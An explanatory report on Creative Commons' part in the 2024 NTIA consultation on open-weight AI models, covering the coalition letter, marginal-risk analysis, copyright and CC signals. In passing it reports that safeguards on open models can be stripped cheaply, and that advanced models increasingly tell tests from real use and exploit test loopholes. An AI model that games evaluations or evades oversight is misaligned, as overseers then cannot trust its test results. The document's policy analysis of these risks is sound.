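# Creative Commons and the NTIA consultation on open-weight AI models

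## The consultation and what Creative Commons signed

In early 2024 the US government asked the public what, if anything, it should do about powerful AI models that anyone can download. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, ran the consultation and reported to the President that July. Creative Commons, a nonprofit best known for its copyright licences, took part by signing a joint letter with 22 other organisations and 24 academics.

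Creative Commons writes standard licences that authors use to give everyone advance permission to copy and share their work. In a position paper for a workshop on AI and the web, Creative Commons (2024) described the licences as enabling "more permissive use and reuse than default copyright would otherwise allow". Its wider interest is the digital commons, meaning the works, data and software that anyone may use and share under open terms. Discussing AI in the same paper, the organisation wrote that most people who shared their work openly could not have foreseen how machines might one day use it.

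### Model weights and what changes on release

An AI model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a typed question, into an output. During training, a computer adjusts the weights over many examples until the model does roughly what its developers want. The model's design and training data matter too, but someone who has the weights, and the software and hardware to run them, has a working model.

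Many developers keep their models' weights private. Customers use these models through a website or an API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another), and only the answers leave the company's servers. An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, whether or not the developer also releases the code and training data. By 2024, Meta, Google, Mistral, Stability AI and the Allen Institute for AI had released such models, though not always their most advanced ones.

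The agency's final report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), describes three consequences of a release. The first is that users can change the model. They can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new data, such as text in a language the developer neglected. They can also shrink it or merge it with other models without new data. These changes cost far less than training a model from scratch. The same techniques let users remove the developer's safeguards and share the altered model. Users of closed models also get around safeguards, with cleverly worded prompts or by fine-tuning through an API, but the NTIA judged that open-weight models have significantly fewer such safeguards overall.

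The developer also gives up control for good. A company can cut off a customer who abuses a closed model, but it cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded. If a hosting site such as Hugging Face deletes its copy, others will keep circulating. Mistral, a French AI company, released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central owner who could withdraw the file. The NTIA did see some limit to this, because very large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, where legal tools such as takedown requests are more effective.

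Finally, people can run the model on computers they own or rent, so a hospital or a bank can use it without sending confidential data to the developer. This also means the developer can no longer see what people do with the model, including those who use it to do harm.

People often loosely call such models "open source". Open-source software comes under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it without restriction. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US digital-rights nonprofit, noted in its comment to the agency, *Dual-Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), that many but not all open-weight models meet that standard. Some developers publish under "responsible AI" licences, which forbid certain uses. The NTIA observed that these restrictions can be hard to enforce.

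A programmer can read source code and see what it does, but weights are closer to object code, the machine-readable form of a finished program, as the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, argued in its comment to the agency. Developers who release weights may also keep the data and code that produced them private. CDT still considered the history of open-source software a sensible guide, since both kinds of release let outsiders study, adapt and deploy a product without asking its maker. It added that the past benefits of open-source software do not guarantee similar benefits from AI.

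Openness also comes in degrees. A developer can share a model's weights only with vetted researchers, or release a model in stages and watch for problems at each stage. It can also publish a base model and keep the consumer product built on it closed.

### The consultation

The consultation began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.6 directed the Secretary of Commerce to gather public views on open weights and then report to the President with recommendations. The Secretary was to act through the head of the NTIA and consult the Secretary of State.

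The order covered "dual-use foundation models". These have at least tens of billions of parameters (here, weights), are trained on broad data and work across many kinds of task. They must also perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. A model with safeguards against these uses still counts, which is important for open-weight models because users can readily remove the safeguards. Many popular open-weight models were too small to meet the definition, but the agency invited comments on those too.

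NTIA posted its request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), on its website on 21 February 2024. It formally published the request in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 26 February and opened docket NTIA-2023-0009 for comments (NTIA, 2024). Comments were due thirty days later, on 27 March.

The NTIA asked how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, whether anyone can regain control over weights after release, and whether the computing power used in training is a good measure of risk. It also asked how the risks of open weights compare with those of closed models and of other software. Other questions were about licensing, and few organisations knew more about standard open licences than Creative Commons. The NTIA asked which licences developers use for weights, what trade-offs each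 involves, whether conflicting "open" licences might keep AI components from working together, and whether standard licence terms would help.

On 5 April NTIA (2024) announced that it had received 332 written comments, and its final report repeats that figure. A round-up by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, gives the number as 362. The agency's own count is the better one to use. NTIA staff also held two public events, and in July 2024 the agency published its report, which concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions at that time but did not rule them out for the future.

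None of this could restrict a model directly, because the NTIA's main legal role is to advise the President on telecommunications and information policy. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank that opposed restrictions, wrote in its comment, *AI model openness is a question for the market, not regulators* (2024), that the agency "is not a policymaking body". Binding rules would have had to come from elsewhere, such as Congress or, for exports, the Bureau of Industry and Security, another part of the Commerce Department.

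### The coalition letter

The letter Creative Commons signed, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), is dated 25 March 2024, two days before the deadline. Mozilla drafted it with CDT, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Letter to U.S. Commerce Secretary Raimondo urging protection of openness and transparency* (2024).

The signatories addressed the letter to Gina Raimondo, the Secretary of Commerce, rather than to the NTIA. They sent copies to 23 other officials, including Alan Davidson, who headed the NTIA, and Alan Estevez, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security. Both agencies reported to Raimondo. The signatories asked for a chance to comment if Estevez's bureau ever proposed export controls on AI models.

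In one sentence each, the three points of the letter that Creative Commons signed are these:

1. Open models can bring significant benefits to society, and policy should sustain and expand those benefits.
2. Policy should rest on clear evidence of marginal risk, which is the risk that open weights add beyond closed models and existing technology.
3. Where officials can define such a risk well, they should consider a wide range of remedies and fit the remedy to the harm.

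The signatories closed by asking for more government support for research into open approaches and better standards for testing and releasing open models. They also asked that the agencies responsible for competition, civil rights and science have a say in the NTIA's report, alongside the national security agencies. They did not address the NTIA's questions about licences.

The letter was signed by 23 organisations and 24 individual academics. Mozilla (2024) rounded the total of 47 to "nearly 50", and *OTI Joins Civil Society Organizations and Academics in Urging the Commerce Department* (2024) confirms the count, reporting that the Open Technology Institute joined 46 others. The organisations had varied aims. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Fight for the Future campaign on digital rights, the National Fair Housing Alliance works against housing discrimination, and the R Street Institute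 favours free markets. Two signatories, the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI, release open-weight models and so had a direct stake in the outcome. The academics included the security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientists Percy Liang and Arvind Narayanan.

The signatories wrote that they came to openness in AI "from a wide range of perspectives" and were setting out broad points of consensus. Such a varied coalition can agree only on fairly general things, so a signature commits an organisation to the letter's text and not to anything a fellow signatory published elsewhere. Mozilla, one of the drafters, went further when it announced the letter, accusing companies that favour closed systems of having a "clear agenda to stifle competition and limit oversight". The letter contains no such charge, so Creative Commons' signature is no evidence that it shared Mozilla's view.

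### What Creative Commons published, and whether it filed separately

On 28 March, the day after the deadline, Creative Commons announced that it had signed the letter in a short post, *CC Joins Civil Society Letter Urging U.S. to Support Openness and Transparency* (2024). It presented the letter as a continuation of its work in Europe, where over the previous year it had joined others in defending open science and open source in the debate over the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. It now saw the same debate intensifying in the United States.

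The post is cautious. It described the coalition as "urging a tailored, evidence-driven approach" and mentioned the benefits of open models only briefly. The only sentence it quoted from the letter is a concession that begins "We do not claim that openness is always beneficial". Creative Commons then explained that officials should weigh the risk of an open model against the alternatives, such as a closed model or another digital tool that serves the same purpose, and that they may have less restrictive ways to deal with a risk than limiting openness. It added no argument of its own about copyright, licences or the commons.

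Creative Commons also did not mention any comment of its own to the NTIA. It might well have sent one, since the signatories had written that many of their organisations were submitting more detailed comments. At least nine of the 23 submitted their own: CDT, Mozilla, the Open Technology Institute, the Open Source Initiative, EleutherAI, the Partnership on AI, the R Street Institute, Public Knowledge and Engine.

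No separate filing by Creative Commons has been found. The NTIA cited dozens of individual comments in the 286 endnotes to its report, none of them from Creative Commons. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* summarises 31 submissions, including one from the Wikimedia Foundation, which also promotes free knowledge, but none from Creative Commons. Both documents cover only a selection of the more than 300 comments, so these absences are weak evidence that Creative Commons did not file separately.

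Creative Commons' past practice is somewhat better evidence of whether it sent the NTIA its own comment. When the US Copyright Office consulted on AI and copyright in 2023, Creative Commons sent a response and announced it about a week after the comment period closed, in *CC Responds to the United States Copyright Office Notice of Inquiry* (2023). It would probably have published a similar notice if it had written to the NTIA. Its page of posts about the NTIA lists only a filing in an older Commerce Department inquiry into copyright, but the page is incomplete, since it also omits the March 2024 post. Creative Commons most likely relied on the joint letter instead of sending its own comment. Only the public docket on Regulations.gov could settle the question.

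It is also a little uncertain whether anyone lodged the letter in that docket, because it bears no docket number. *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a different joint comment that a group of civil and human rights organisations sent on 27 March, is addressed to the NTIA's chief counsel and quotes the number in its heading. The best evidence that the letter was lodged is CDT's own 40-page comment, which refers to "our attached joint letter". This suggests that CDT submitted the two together, though the copy of the comment on its website has no attachment. The agency's staff certainly read the letter, because they cite it in the report, but they cite the copy on CDT's website and not a docket entry. If CDT did attach it, Creative Commons is in the official record as a co-signatory of an attachment to CDT's comment.

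## The benefits of openness and the digital commons

The letter that Creative Commons signed begins its case for open models with open-source software. The signatories wrote that open-source programs have for decades been building blocks for everything from making art to designing vaccines. The US government is one of the biggest users, and it funds open-source work on cybersecurity, human rights and cancer research. AI had already benefited from researchers openly sharing AlexNet, an influential design for image recognition; the programming toolkits PyTorch and TensorFlow; and their work on attention, a technique central to today's language models.

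The signatories expected open models to bring more of these benefits. Startups and small businesses could build on an existing model, and scientists could fine-tune one cheaply and check each other's results. Regulators, journalists and civil-rights groups could examine how a system treats different groups. The signatories cited research by Stephen Casper and colleagues, who found that auditors with access to a model's inner workings can test and interpret it more thoroughly. Independent researchers could also study the dangers of AI and share their methods with the officials who have to monitor it.

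The only figures in this part of the letter are about software. The signatories wrote that open source is worth more than $8 trillion and is part of 96% of commercial software.

### What the two figures measure

The $8 trillion is an estimate of what it would cost to replace the open-source software that businesses use. It comes from *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), a Harvard Business School working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou. According to The Stack, a technology news site, they used scans of websites to help identify the software in use, and counted its lines of code. They then used COCOMO II, a standard model for costing software projects, to estimate the labour needed to write that much code. The total excludes operating systems such as Linux.

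The signatories quoted only the larger of two estimates for replacing the open-source software that firms use. That estimate, $8.8 trillion, assumes every firm would have to write its own copy. It is about 2,100 times the smaller estimate, $4.15 billion, which assumes programmers would rewrite all the software once and everyone would share the result. For example, a program that costs $100,000 to write and that 2,000 firms use would add $100,000 to the smaller total and $200 million to the larger one.

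Firms would be unlikely to spend that much in practice. If a free program did not exist, some company would probably write one and sell it to others, and some firms would do without. The estimated value to users also ranges widely, from $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion in the Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions*. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, sponsored the Harvard study. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, thought the study fundamentally flawed, though helpful in parts. The estimate could also be too low because, as *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source Software Development* (2024) points out, counting lines of code ignores maintenance and the non-technical work that keeps a project going.

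The study supports the more modest claim that sharing software can save its users far more than the software cost to write. It can't be used to estimate the value of open AI models, because people don't write model weights line by line.

The 96% figure comes from the software company Synopsys, which analysed 1,067 commercial codebases in 17 industries in 2023 and found some open source in 96% of them. A codebase is all the code behind a product. The figure doesn't measure how much of each codebase is open source, because one with a single small open-source component counts the same as one that is almost entirely open source. The signatories also stretched the finding slightly by applying it to commercial software in general, when Synopsys had studied only a sample.

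### Weights without training data

AI models, like software, cost a great deal to make and very little to copy. The NTIA compared them to books and television shows for this reason. When a developer releases a model's weights, thousands of other people can avoid the cost of training their own.

The comparison is weaker for what people can do with their copy. A programmer who has source code can correct a fault and rebuild the program. Someone who has only a model's weights cannot look up which texts or pictures it was trained on, or remove the bad ones and train it again. The signatories' hope for reproducible research is only partly justified, because other scientists can repeat an experiment on the same model but not the training that produced it.

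Open-source projects also improve because users send back corrections. This happens with models too, and the NTIA mentioned community work on running them more efficiently. But it quoted academics who noted that developers of open models generally do not see the user feedback and usage logs that developers of closed models learn from. Users customise open models heavily, so their efforts are spread across many versions.

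Few organisations could afford to repeat the training, even with the training data. The NTIA reported that Meta expected to spend over $7 billion in 2024 on GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and to have 350,000 of one leading type by year-end. Leading universities had hundreds. A proposed national programme to give researchers computing power would have cost $2.6 billion over six years.

### Benefits and competition in the NTIA's report

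The NTIA accepted most of the benefits on the signatories' list. Academics and nonprofits that cannot afford to train a large model can study one someone else has released. A startup can build a chatbot or a legal-analysis tool without depending on a model developer that might cut off API access if the startup became a rival. Communities too small to interest a large company can adapt a model for themselves. Artists can experiment with advanced tools without paying for a closed model.

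The agency was more precise about auditing than the signatories were. It judged that most useful tests of these models require access to the weights, but that the weights alone are not enough for more exhaustive tests. It also gave an example of how adapting a model can make it safer. A company that turns an open model into an online therapy chatbot can add filters for harmful mental-health advice, which the developer of a general-purpose model might never think of.

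The NTIA had more doubts about competition. It warned that the availability of weights "alone may be insufficient" to bring large and lasting benefits. Those benefits seem more likely when people also have training data, computing power, skilled staff and money for research. Open weights could increase competition among products built on AI models while doing little to change who can train the leading models. The market might then appear to have many more competitors, even though a few companies still controlled most of the computing power and talent.

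The NTIA warned that a company can also have selfish reasons to release a model. If enough people build on it, the company sets the standard for everyone else, gets free improvements from outside contributors and may drive competitors out. The agency based this warning on the history of open-source software, which the signatories had cited as encouraging. It wrote that open source has added trillions to the global economy, but that some argue it has also increased global inequality, and that today's dominant technology companies grew up in an era that embraced it. The agency hoped that open models would make the industry less reliant on a few systems, but noted that one very popular open model could recreate that reliance.

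Open weights mainly help people who build on existing models, and how much they help depends on what other resources those people have. This is a weaker claim than the signatories' first point.

### What the letter leaves out

The letter does not cover copyright, Creative Commons' own field. The signatories did not discuss training data or whether creators had consented to the use of their work, and the only licensing they mentioned is the kind that export controls would require. Apart from Creative Commons' name, the word "commons" appears only once, in a footnote citing Chinmayi Sharma's law review article "Tragedy of the Digital Commons" (2022). The title refers to the old idea that people will ruin a shared resource if nobody has to look after it, but the signatories quoted the article only to show how much of modern life depends on open-source software.

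The NTIA largely set intellectual property aside too. It wrote that the subject was not its main focus, though it would be relevant to any decision to restrict weights. It pointed to the Copyright Office, which was studying how fair use, the US rule that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission, applies to AI training.

But copyright could affect open-weight models directly. If a model's weights contain copies of the works it learned from, a developer who publishes the weights may also be publishing those copies. Courts have reached different conclusions about particular models. *Keeping the Internet Human*, a Creative Commons presentation (Hollich, 2026), summarises a British ruling that the image model Stable Diffusion is not an infringing copy because it does not store the works. It also lists a German case in which the court found that OpenAI had infringed copyright by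 storing song lyrics in its model.

### Creative Commons in its own name

Creative Commons had addressed these questions before it signed the letter, arguing in its 2023 response to the Copyright Office that training generative AI is generally fair use under US law. It compared training to earlier technological uses that courts had allowed, such as Google's scanning of library books in *Authors Guild v. Google*. It reasoned that a developer who trains a model on a picture uses the picture for a fundamentally different purpose from the artist's. Hollich lists one later US court decision that training is fair use and another that it is not.

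In the same response, Creative Commons said that US copyright law did not need to require opt-outs, and it preferred voluntary, standardised ways for creators to express their wishes. It also wanted outsiders to be able to "look under the hood" of AI models, though under rules separate from copyright law. Its support for outside scrutiny was the part of the response closest to the letter's case for openness.

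The fair-use argument is awkward for Creative Commons because it limits what the organisation's own licences can require. A Creative Commons licence can set conditions only on uses that would otherwise need the copyright holder's permission. If training is fair use, it needs no permission, so a developer can ignore those conditions, including the duty to credit the author.

Creative Commons launched CC signals in June 2025 to try to get something back from AI developers without stronger copyright. It stated its principle as "the commons is under threat but expanding copyright is not the solution". The idea was that people who share works would attach standard requests to them, and that developers would come to honour these as good practice. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the draft let people ask for money or help in kind, for themselves or for the wider community. They could also reserve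 a work for open-source AI, which they could define as AI whose weights are available under a free licence.

This last option adds a reason for openness that is missing from the letter. The signatories had described open weights as a benefit to society but did not discuss what developers owed the people whose work they had used. Under the draft signal, a developer who used the commons to build a model would contribute that model in return.

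The response to CC signals was often hostile. Within a week, Creative Commons' *Why CC Signals* (2025) acknowledged a deeper complaint, that AI seemed to be "happening to us all, rather than with or for us all". In a later summary of the feedback, Creative Commons reported concerns that it was putting AI companies ahead of creators and lending legitimacy to AI training. Many people asked why they could not opt out, and others doubted that asking politely would achieve anything. *Seven Questions About CC Signals* (2026), on the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, also objected that the signals were requests that bound nobody.

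Creative Commons came to agree with much of this. In its *Update on CC Signals* (April 2026), it conceded that preference signals without enforcement "do not meaningfully shift power", and that conditional access to knowledge is sometimes better than no access. It had considered adding AI terms to its licences but decided against it for now. The licences deliberately cover only copyright and related rights, and people rely on their terms being standard. Some of its supporters see any control over AI beyond copyright as a betrayal of the open movement, while others think such control is essential.

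The following month, Creative Commons' *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026) laid out a new plan, in which attribution would become a requirement instead of a preference. Since it is hard to credit sources in a model's ordinary answers, the organisation would begin with systems that look up documents before they respond. It would support opt-outs from AI use, as long as they left room for research, preservation and other work in the public interest. It would also develop enforceable terms for access to large collections. Neither the April post nor the May post mentions the draft option that reserved works for open-source AI.

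Anna Tumadóttir, the chief executive of Creative Commons, explained the change in *A Principled Approach as the Sands Shift* (2026). Creative Commons had already made part of her argument in 2019. After news broke that IBM had built a facial-recognition dataset largely from openly licensed Flickr photos, it called copyright a poor tool for protecting privacy or policing research ethics. The organisation's willingness to look for other legal tools was new.

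Tumadóttir's main fear is that the commons will shrink. In *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use and Protect the Commons* (2026), she and Lisa Macpherson of Public Knowledge, which also signed the 2024 letter, write that this is already happening because AI companies treat shared knowledge as free raw material and lock up the best data in exclusive deals, and because publishers then defend themselves with blocks, lawsuits and tighter licences. They warn that large developers and rights holders may benefit while everyone else is shut out. Small developers, whom the signatories most hoped open models would help, could be among the losers. Free weights give them a model to start from, but they still need data to adapt it.

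By November 2026 CC Signals had become a standard contract. Creative Commons explained in *Advancing CC Signals* (2026) that an archive or publisher could use it when offering bulk access to a collection, for example through an API or a downloadable dataset. The Wikimedia Foundation and Cambridge University Press and Assessment were among the organisations that discussed it in Chicago that month, and Creative Commons plans a public test version for early 2027. Unlike the original signals, a contract is enforceable, but only against those who agree to it, so it may do little about a developer who collects the same works from public web pages. For people choosing a licence for their own work, Hollich recommends the most permissive one that meets their goals, because stricter licences make works harder for people to use and do little to keep AI out.

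## Whether open weights add risk

Creative Commons and the other signatories asked officials in the second point of their letter to judge open models by their marginal risk, the danger they add to what already exists. If people can already get the same harmful help from a closed chatbot or a search engine, an open model that also provides it adds little danger, so officials have little reason to treat open models more strictly.

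The signatories took this idea from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Several of the paper's authors, including Sayash Kapoor, Percy Liang and Arvind Narayanan, also signed the letter. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps in Kapoor and colleagues' method. Analysts first specify the threat, then assess how serious it would be without open models and how good the existing defences are. Next they gather evidence of what open weights add to the threat and consider how hard it would be to defend against that addition. Finally, they state their assumptions and uncertainties.

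Kapoor and colleagues compared earlier studies with these steps and found that the studies covered different steps and made different assumptions, which explained some of the disagreement about misuse. They judged the marginal risk to be low in some cases. In others, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, there was too little research to tell, so the risk could be high.

### The disinformation example

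The signatories illustrated the test with disinformation. They wrote that anyone who claims open models make disinformation campaigns easier should compare those models with closed ones, such as the image generator DALL-E 3, and with existing tools such as Photoshop. In a footnote they quoted a 2023 essay by Kapoor and Narayanan: "the bottleneck for successful disinformation operations is not the cost of creating it".

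False content has little effect until many people see and believe it. If a campaign spends 5% of its budget on making content and the rest on getting people to see it, a model that made the content for free would cut the campaign's costs by only 5%.

The argument is weaker if AI changes the quality or quantity of false content, not only the cost of producing it. The NTIA quoted researchers who expected generative models to improve the content and allow propaganda tailored to its audience. They also feared that foreign campaigns might write with more cultural and linguistic skill. Photoshop doesn't write text, so it is the wrong comparison for that, but closed chatbots do. Enough false content might also overwhelm the platform staff who try to stop it, making it easier to distribute. Some researchers doubted that this would happen.

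The agency called assessments "mixed" on whether open models pose a distinct disinformation risk. It repeated the bottleneck argument and cited the same essay as the signatories, so the two documents aren't independent support for it. On political deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or videos), the agency thought open models might not make the problem much worse, because closed models could already produce them. In January 2024, someone used a closed voice-cloning model to imitate President Biden and discourage people from voting in New Hampshire. The case shows that closed models can do this kind of harm, but not how much more of it open models would cause.

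### The NTIA's three conditions

The NTIA used a stricter test than the signatories had proposed. It counted a risk or benefit as marginal only if it met all three of these conditions:

1. It is larger for dual-use foundation models with open weights than for those with closed weights.
2. It is larger for dual-use foundation models than for other technologies, such as search engines, and for AI models outside the definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
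3. It comes from models that developers will release in future, over and above the open models already available.

The signatories had asked for the comparisons with closed models and older technologies. In its own comment, CDT had also suggested a comparison with smaller models. The agency added the comparison with earlier open models because no new rule can recall weights that people have already downloaded. It considered this comparison most relevant to policies that would restrict releases. It also warned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another.

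Disinformation did not clearly meet even the condition about closed models, but the NTIA found that open models add to the risk of AI-generated child sexual abuse material and of intimate images made without the subject's consent, compared with both closed models and existing technology. Companies that run closed models can more easily block such requests, and before generative AI, a realistic fake took considerable skill and time. The number of images is itself a danger because it can overwhelm platforms' safety teams and the police. Closed models can cause this harm too, as when someone used one to create the fake intimate images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread online in early 2024.

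The test can therefore count against open models as well as for them. But the finding on sexual imagery, the agency's clearest evidence of marginal risk, does not meet all of the agency's own conditions. The models behind this harm are too small to fit the executive order's definition of dual-use foundation models. The agency discussed one with 860 million parameters and knew of no open text-to-image model with more than 10 billion. The harm is thus no greater for dual-use foundation models than for smaller ones, and it comes largely from weights that are already public. The agency acknowledged that it was extrapolating from smaller models, and expected the threat to grow as open models improved.

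### Size and computing power

The signatories also asked for measures of risk "not solely based on the amount of computing power used to train a model". They quoted Rishi Bommasani, a co-author of the marginal-risk paper, who called the relationship between computing power and impact "quite tenuous". The computing power used in training doesn't measure what people will do with a model.

The NTIA largely agreed. It thought the number of calculations used in training gives a rough idea of a model's abilities and can help officials choose which models to examine more closely. But better designs and training methods gradually make any fixed threshold out of date. The agency gave the example of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as the older Llama 2 70B, but outperformed it on several benchmarks. Only the older model was large enough to meet the executive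 order's definition.

The agency based that comparison on a post on a blogging site for programmers, which is thin evidence and covers only two models. But it had other reasons to distrust size. Some AI tools for designing biological molecules had only hundreds of millions of parameters. The agency also mentioned an AI industry rule of thumb that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls by three quarters each year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1.6 million in three years.

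It is unclear how a regulator should respond to falling costs. A lower threshold would keep capable models within the rules. But if very many people could train such models, the rules might become impossible to enforce, which is a reason to cover fewer models.

The NTIA proposed ten factors for officials to consider. Size and computing power are two of them. The others are:

- the training data
- the model's design and training methods
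- the range of tasks it can do
- specific harmful uses that people have identified
- how many people use it or feel its effects
- abilities that emerge without specific training
- its results in tests
- the kinds of information it handles, such as text, images or genetic data

The agency gave no formula for combining these factors and said their importance would vary from case to case. Using several factors meets the signatories' request to look beyond computing power, but officials would still have to decide how much each one counts.

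### Endnote 30

The NTIA adopted the test that the signatories had recommended, but there is no way to tell whether the letter influenced that choice. The agency wrote that commenters generally agreed with a marginal-risk approach. In endnote 30 of its report, it supported this with quotations from 17 comments and then cited the letter as the work of CDT "et al.", without naming Creative Commons.

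At least five of those 17 comments came from organisations that had also signed the letter: CDT, Mozilla, the Open Technology Institute, Public Knowledge and the Partnership on AI. Others came from Meta, Microsoft and the US Chamber of Commerce. The agency also quoted the definition of marginal risk directly from the paper by Kapoor and colleagues. In its request for comment, a month before the letter, it had already asked how the risks of open and closed models compared. The letter may have added to the impression of broad agreement, but its effect cannot be separated from that of everything else the agency had read.

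Two later endnotes also cite the letter, both for its sentence on how open models help scientific research. They are better evidence that staff used the letter's text, but they don't concern risk.

Commenters who agreed that open models should be compared with existing technology still reached different conclusions. Databricks, a software company that releases open models, told the NTIA that the benefits of even the most advanced open models substantially outweigh their marginal risks. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security endorsed the same comparison but wanted the government to prepare export controls for models with dangerous biological abilities, in case they were needed.

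### Objections to the test

Critics of open releases argue that the comparison with closed models can hide what makes open weights different. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, a submission from the US think tank Center for a New American Security, Withers (2024) pointed out that a developer cannot recall weights if someone later discovers a dangerous ability in the model. By contrast, a developer who wrongly keeps a model closed can still release it later. The signatories' demand for clear evidence is therefore a problem because, as the NTIA also warned, proof of a serious risk might appear only after the release of the model that creates it.

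The agency proposed testing closed models first. Open models tend to catch up with them, so a dangerous ability in a leading closed model may later appear in open ones. This approach works only if officials can examine the closed models and have enough time to act before open models catch up.

Removing an open model's safeguards can be cheap. The NTIA cited one team that did it to a Meta model for less than $200 while keeping its performance. People get around closed models' safeguards too, which reduces the marginal risk of open weights but does not eliminate it. The company behind a closed model can filter requests and improve its defences after an attack, but the NTIA found that these methods do not reliably work once the weights are public. Developers might instead weaken a model's dangerous abilities before releasing it, though the NTIA thought there was limited evidence on how well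 this works. Withers wrote that existing safety training had largely failed to remove such abilities.

A developer of open models cannot cut off an abusive user. OpenAI told the NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using its models, and that this would have been impossible if it had released the weights. OpenAI has a commercial interest in closed models, but the example is real. The NTIA replied that these hackers had chosen closed models, so adversaries might keep using them even when open ones are available. This is a reason to doubt that every attacker will switch to open models, but it does not answer OpenAI's main point, because the company could stop the hackers only while they depended on its servers.

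Comparing new models with existing ones creates another difficulty because small increases in risk can accumulate. If each of ten successive open models makes some harmful task 5% easier than the last, together they make it about 63% easier. Similarly, as closed models become more dangerous, the same open model appears to add less risk by comparison. One solution is to measure total risk against a fixed limit as well as measuring each increase. The NTIA proposed thresholds for particular risks, such as the level of education someone would need to misuse a model successfully. Checking models against such thresholds would detect a gradual increase that comparing each release with the last might miss.

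### How far open models are behind

The longer open models take to catch up with closed ones, the more warning officials get. In 2024 the NTIA received very different estimates of this gap. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, put it at about a year and a half, while the company Unlearn.AI put it at six months to a year. Stability AI, which releases open models, said Meta's Llama 2 70B had rivalled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 after about eight months. Meta and Hugging Face thought no general estimate was possible, partly because the gap depends on the task. An open model may match a closed one on common benchmarks long before it matches it in a specialised field.

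Withers expected the gap to widen. He predicted that training a leading model would cost more than $1 billion within a few years, which fewer developers of open models could afford. Leading companies were also publishing less about their methods and relying more on data that others could not get. Mistral had already kept Mistral Large closed after releasing the weights of its earlier flagship models. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are still some months behind the best closed ones, so the gap has not clearly widened since those estimates.

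### Biological and cyber risk

In July 2024 the NTIA wrote that no existing model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than they could find on the internet. An endnote named Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as a possible exception. The NTIA added that information may not be the main obstacle, since making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill.

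The evidence was limited even then. The Johns Hopkins centre told the agency that the few small studies available had not tested models trained specifically on relevant biological data. The agency agreed that earlier tests might not cover every open model and warned that models much better at multi-step reasoning might pose new risks.

Developers have since released open models with much stronger reasoning, so the 2024 finding can't be relied on for the models of 2026. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 as an example. It argues that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can still get around a model's safeguards, and that later fine-tuning can weaken those safeguards further. This argument is about misuse in general and doesn't measure how much DeepSeek-R1 would help someone make a biological weapon.

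The NTIA was less certain about cyberattacks. In 2024 it thought the extra risk from open weights was unclear and depended on the type of attack and the attacker's existing skill. It expected the largest near-term effect to be on phishing and other deception. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre likewise expected any near-term gain from AI in finding and exploiting software flaws to go mainly to already capable attackers, but thought this might change as better models spread. Open models also help defenders, who have fine-tuned some of them to detect attacks. These judgements, too, are about much weaker models than today's.

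The comparison the signatories asked for is still rare. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that most evaluations do not systematically compare open models with closed models and existing tools. Testing has also become harder, because the most advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. The framework reserves the most intensive testing, including outside audits and continued monitoring after release, for open models that are more capable than any closed one. Officials would have no earlier closed model from which to learn about the risks of such a model.

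## Restricting weights or targeting particular harms

In the third point of the letter that Creative Commons signed, the signatories accepted that openness could make some risks worse. They still warned against broad limits on releasing open weights, such as export controls, which require a government licence to send a technology abroad. They thought such limits could be costly, impractical and perhaps unconstitutional, and that it would work better to target specific harms by enforcing specific laws, such as civil rights law and the law on unfair trade.

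The signatories quoted a Stanford paper by Bommasani and colleagues, who thought the best place to act might be "downstream", between the model and the harm. Their example was the 2023 executive order's plan for stricter checks on people who buy biological sequences. An attacker would have to pass those checks regardless of which model they had used.

This approach depends on having someone to check or punish. A regulator can fine a bank for using an open model that discriminates against borrowers, but it can do much less about an anonymous fraudster in another country.

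The signatories also wanted agencies beyond national security to take part, because those agencies enforce the laws the signatories had in mind for this approach. Copies of the letter went to the heads of the Federal Trade Commission, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

### Cost and practicality

The signatories thought export controls could hold back American companies, as they said limits on encryption in early web browsers had held back international e-commerce. They also thought that controls could hamper safety testing, which often relies on open models, and that small firms would find it harder than large ones to cope with licensing.

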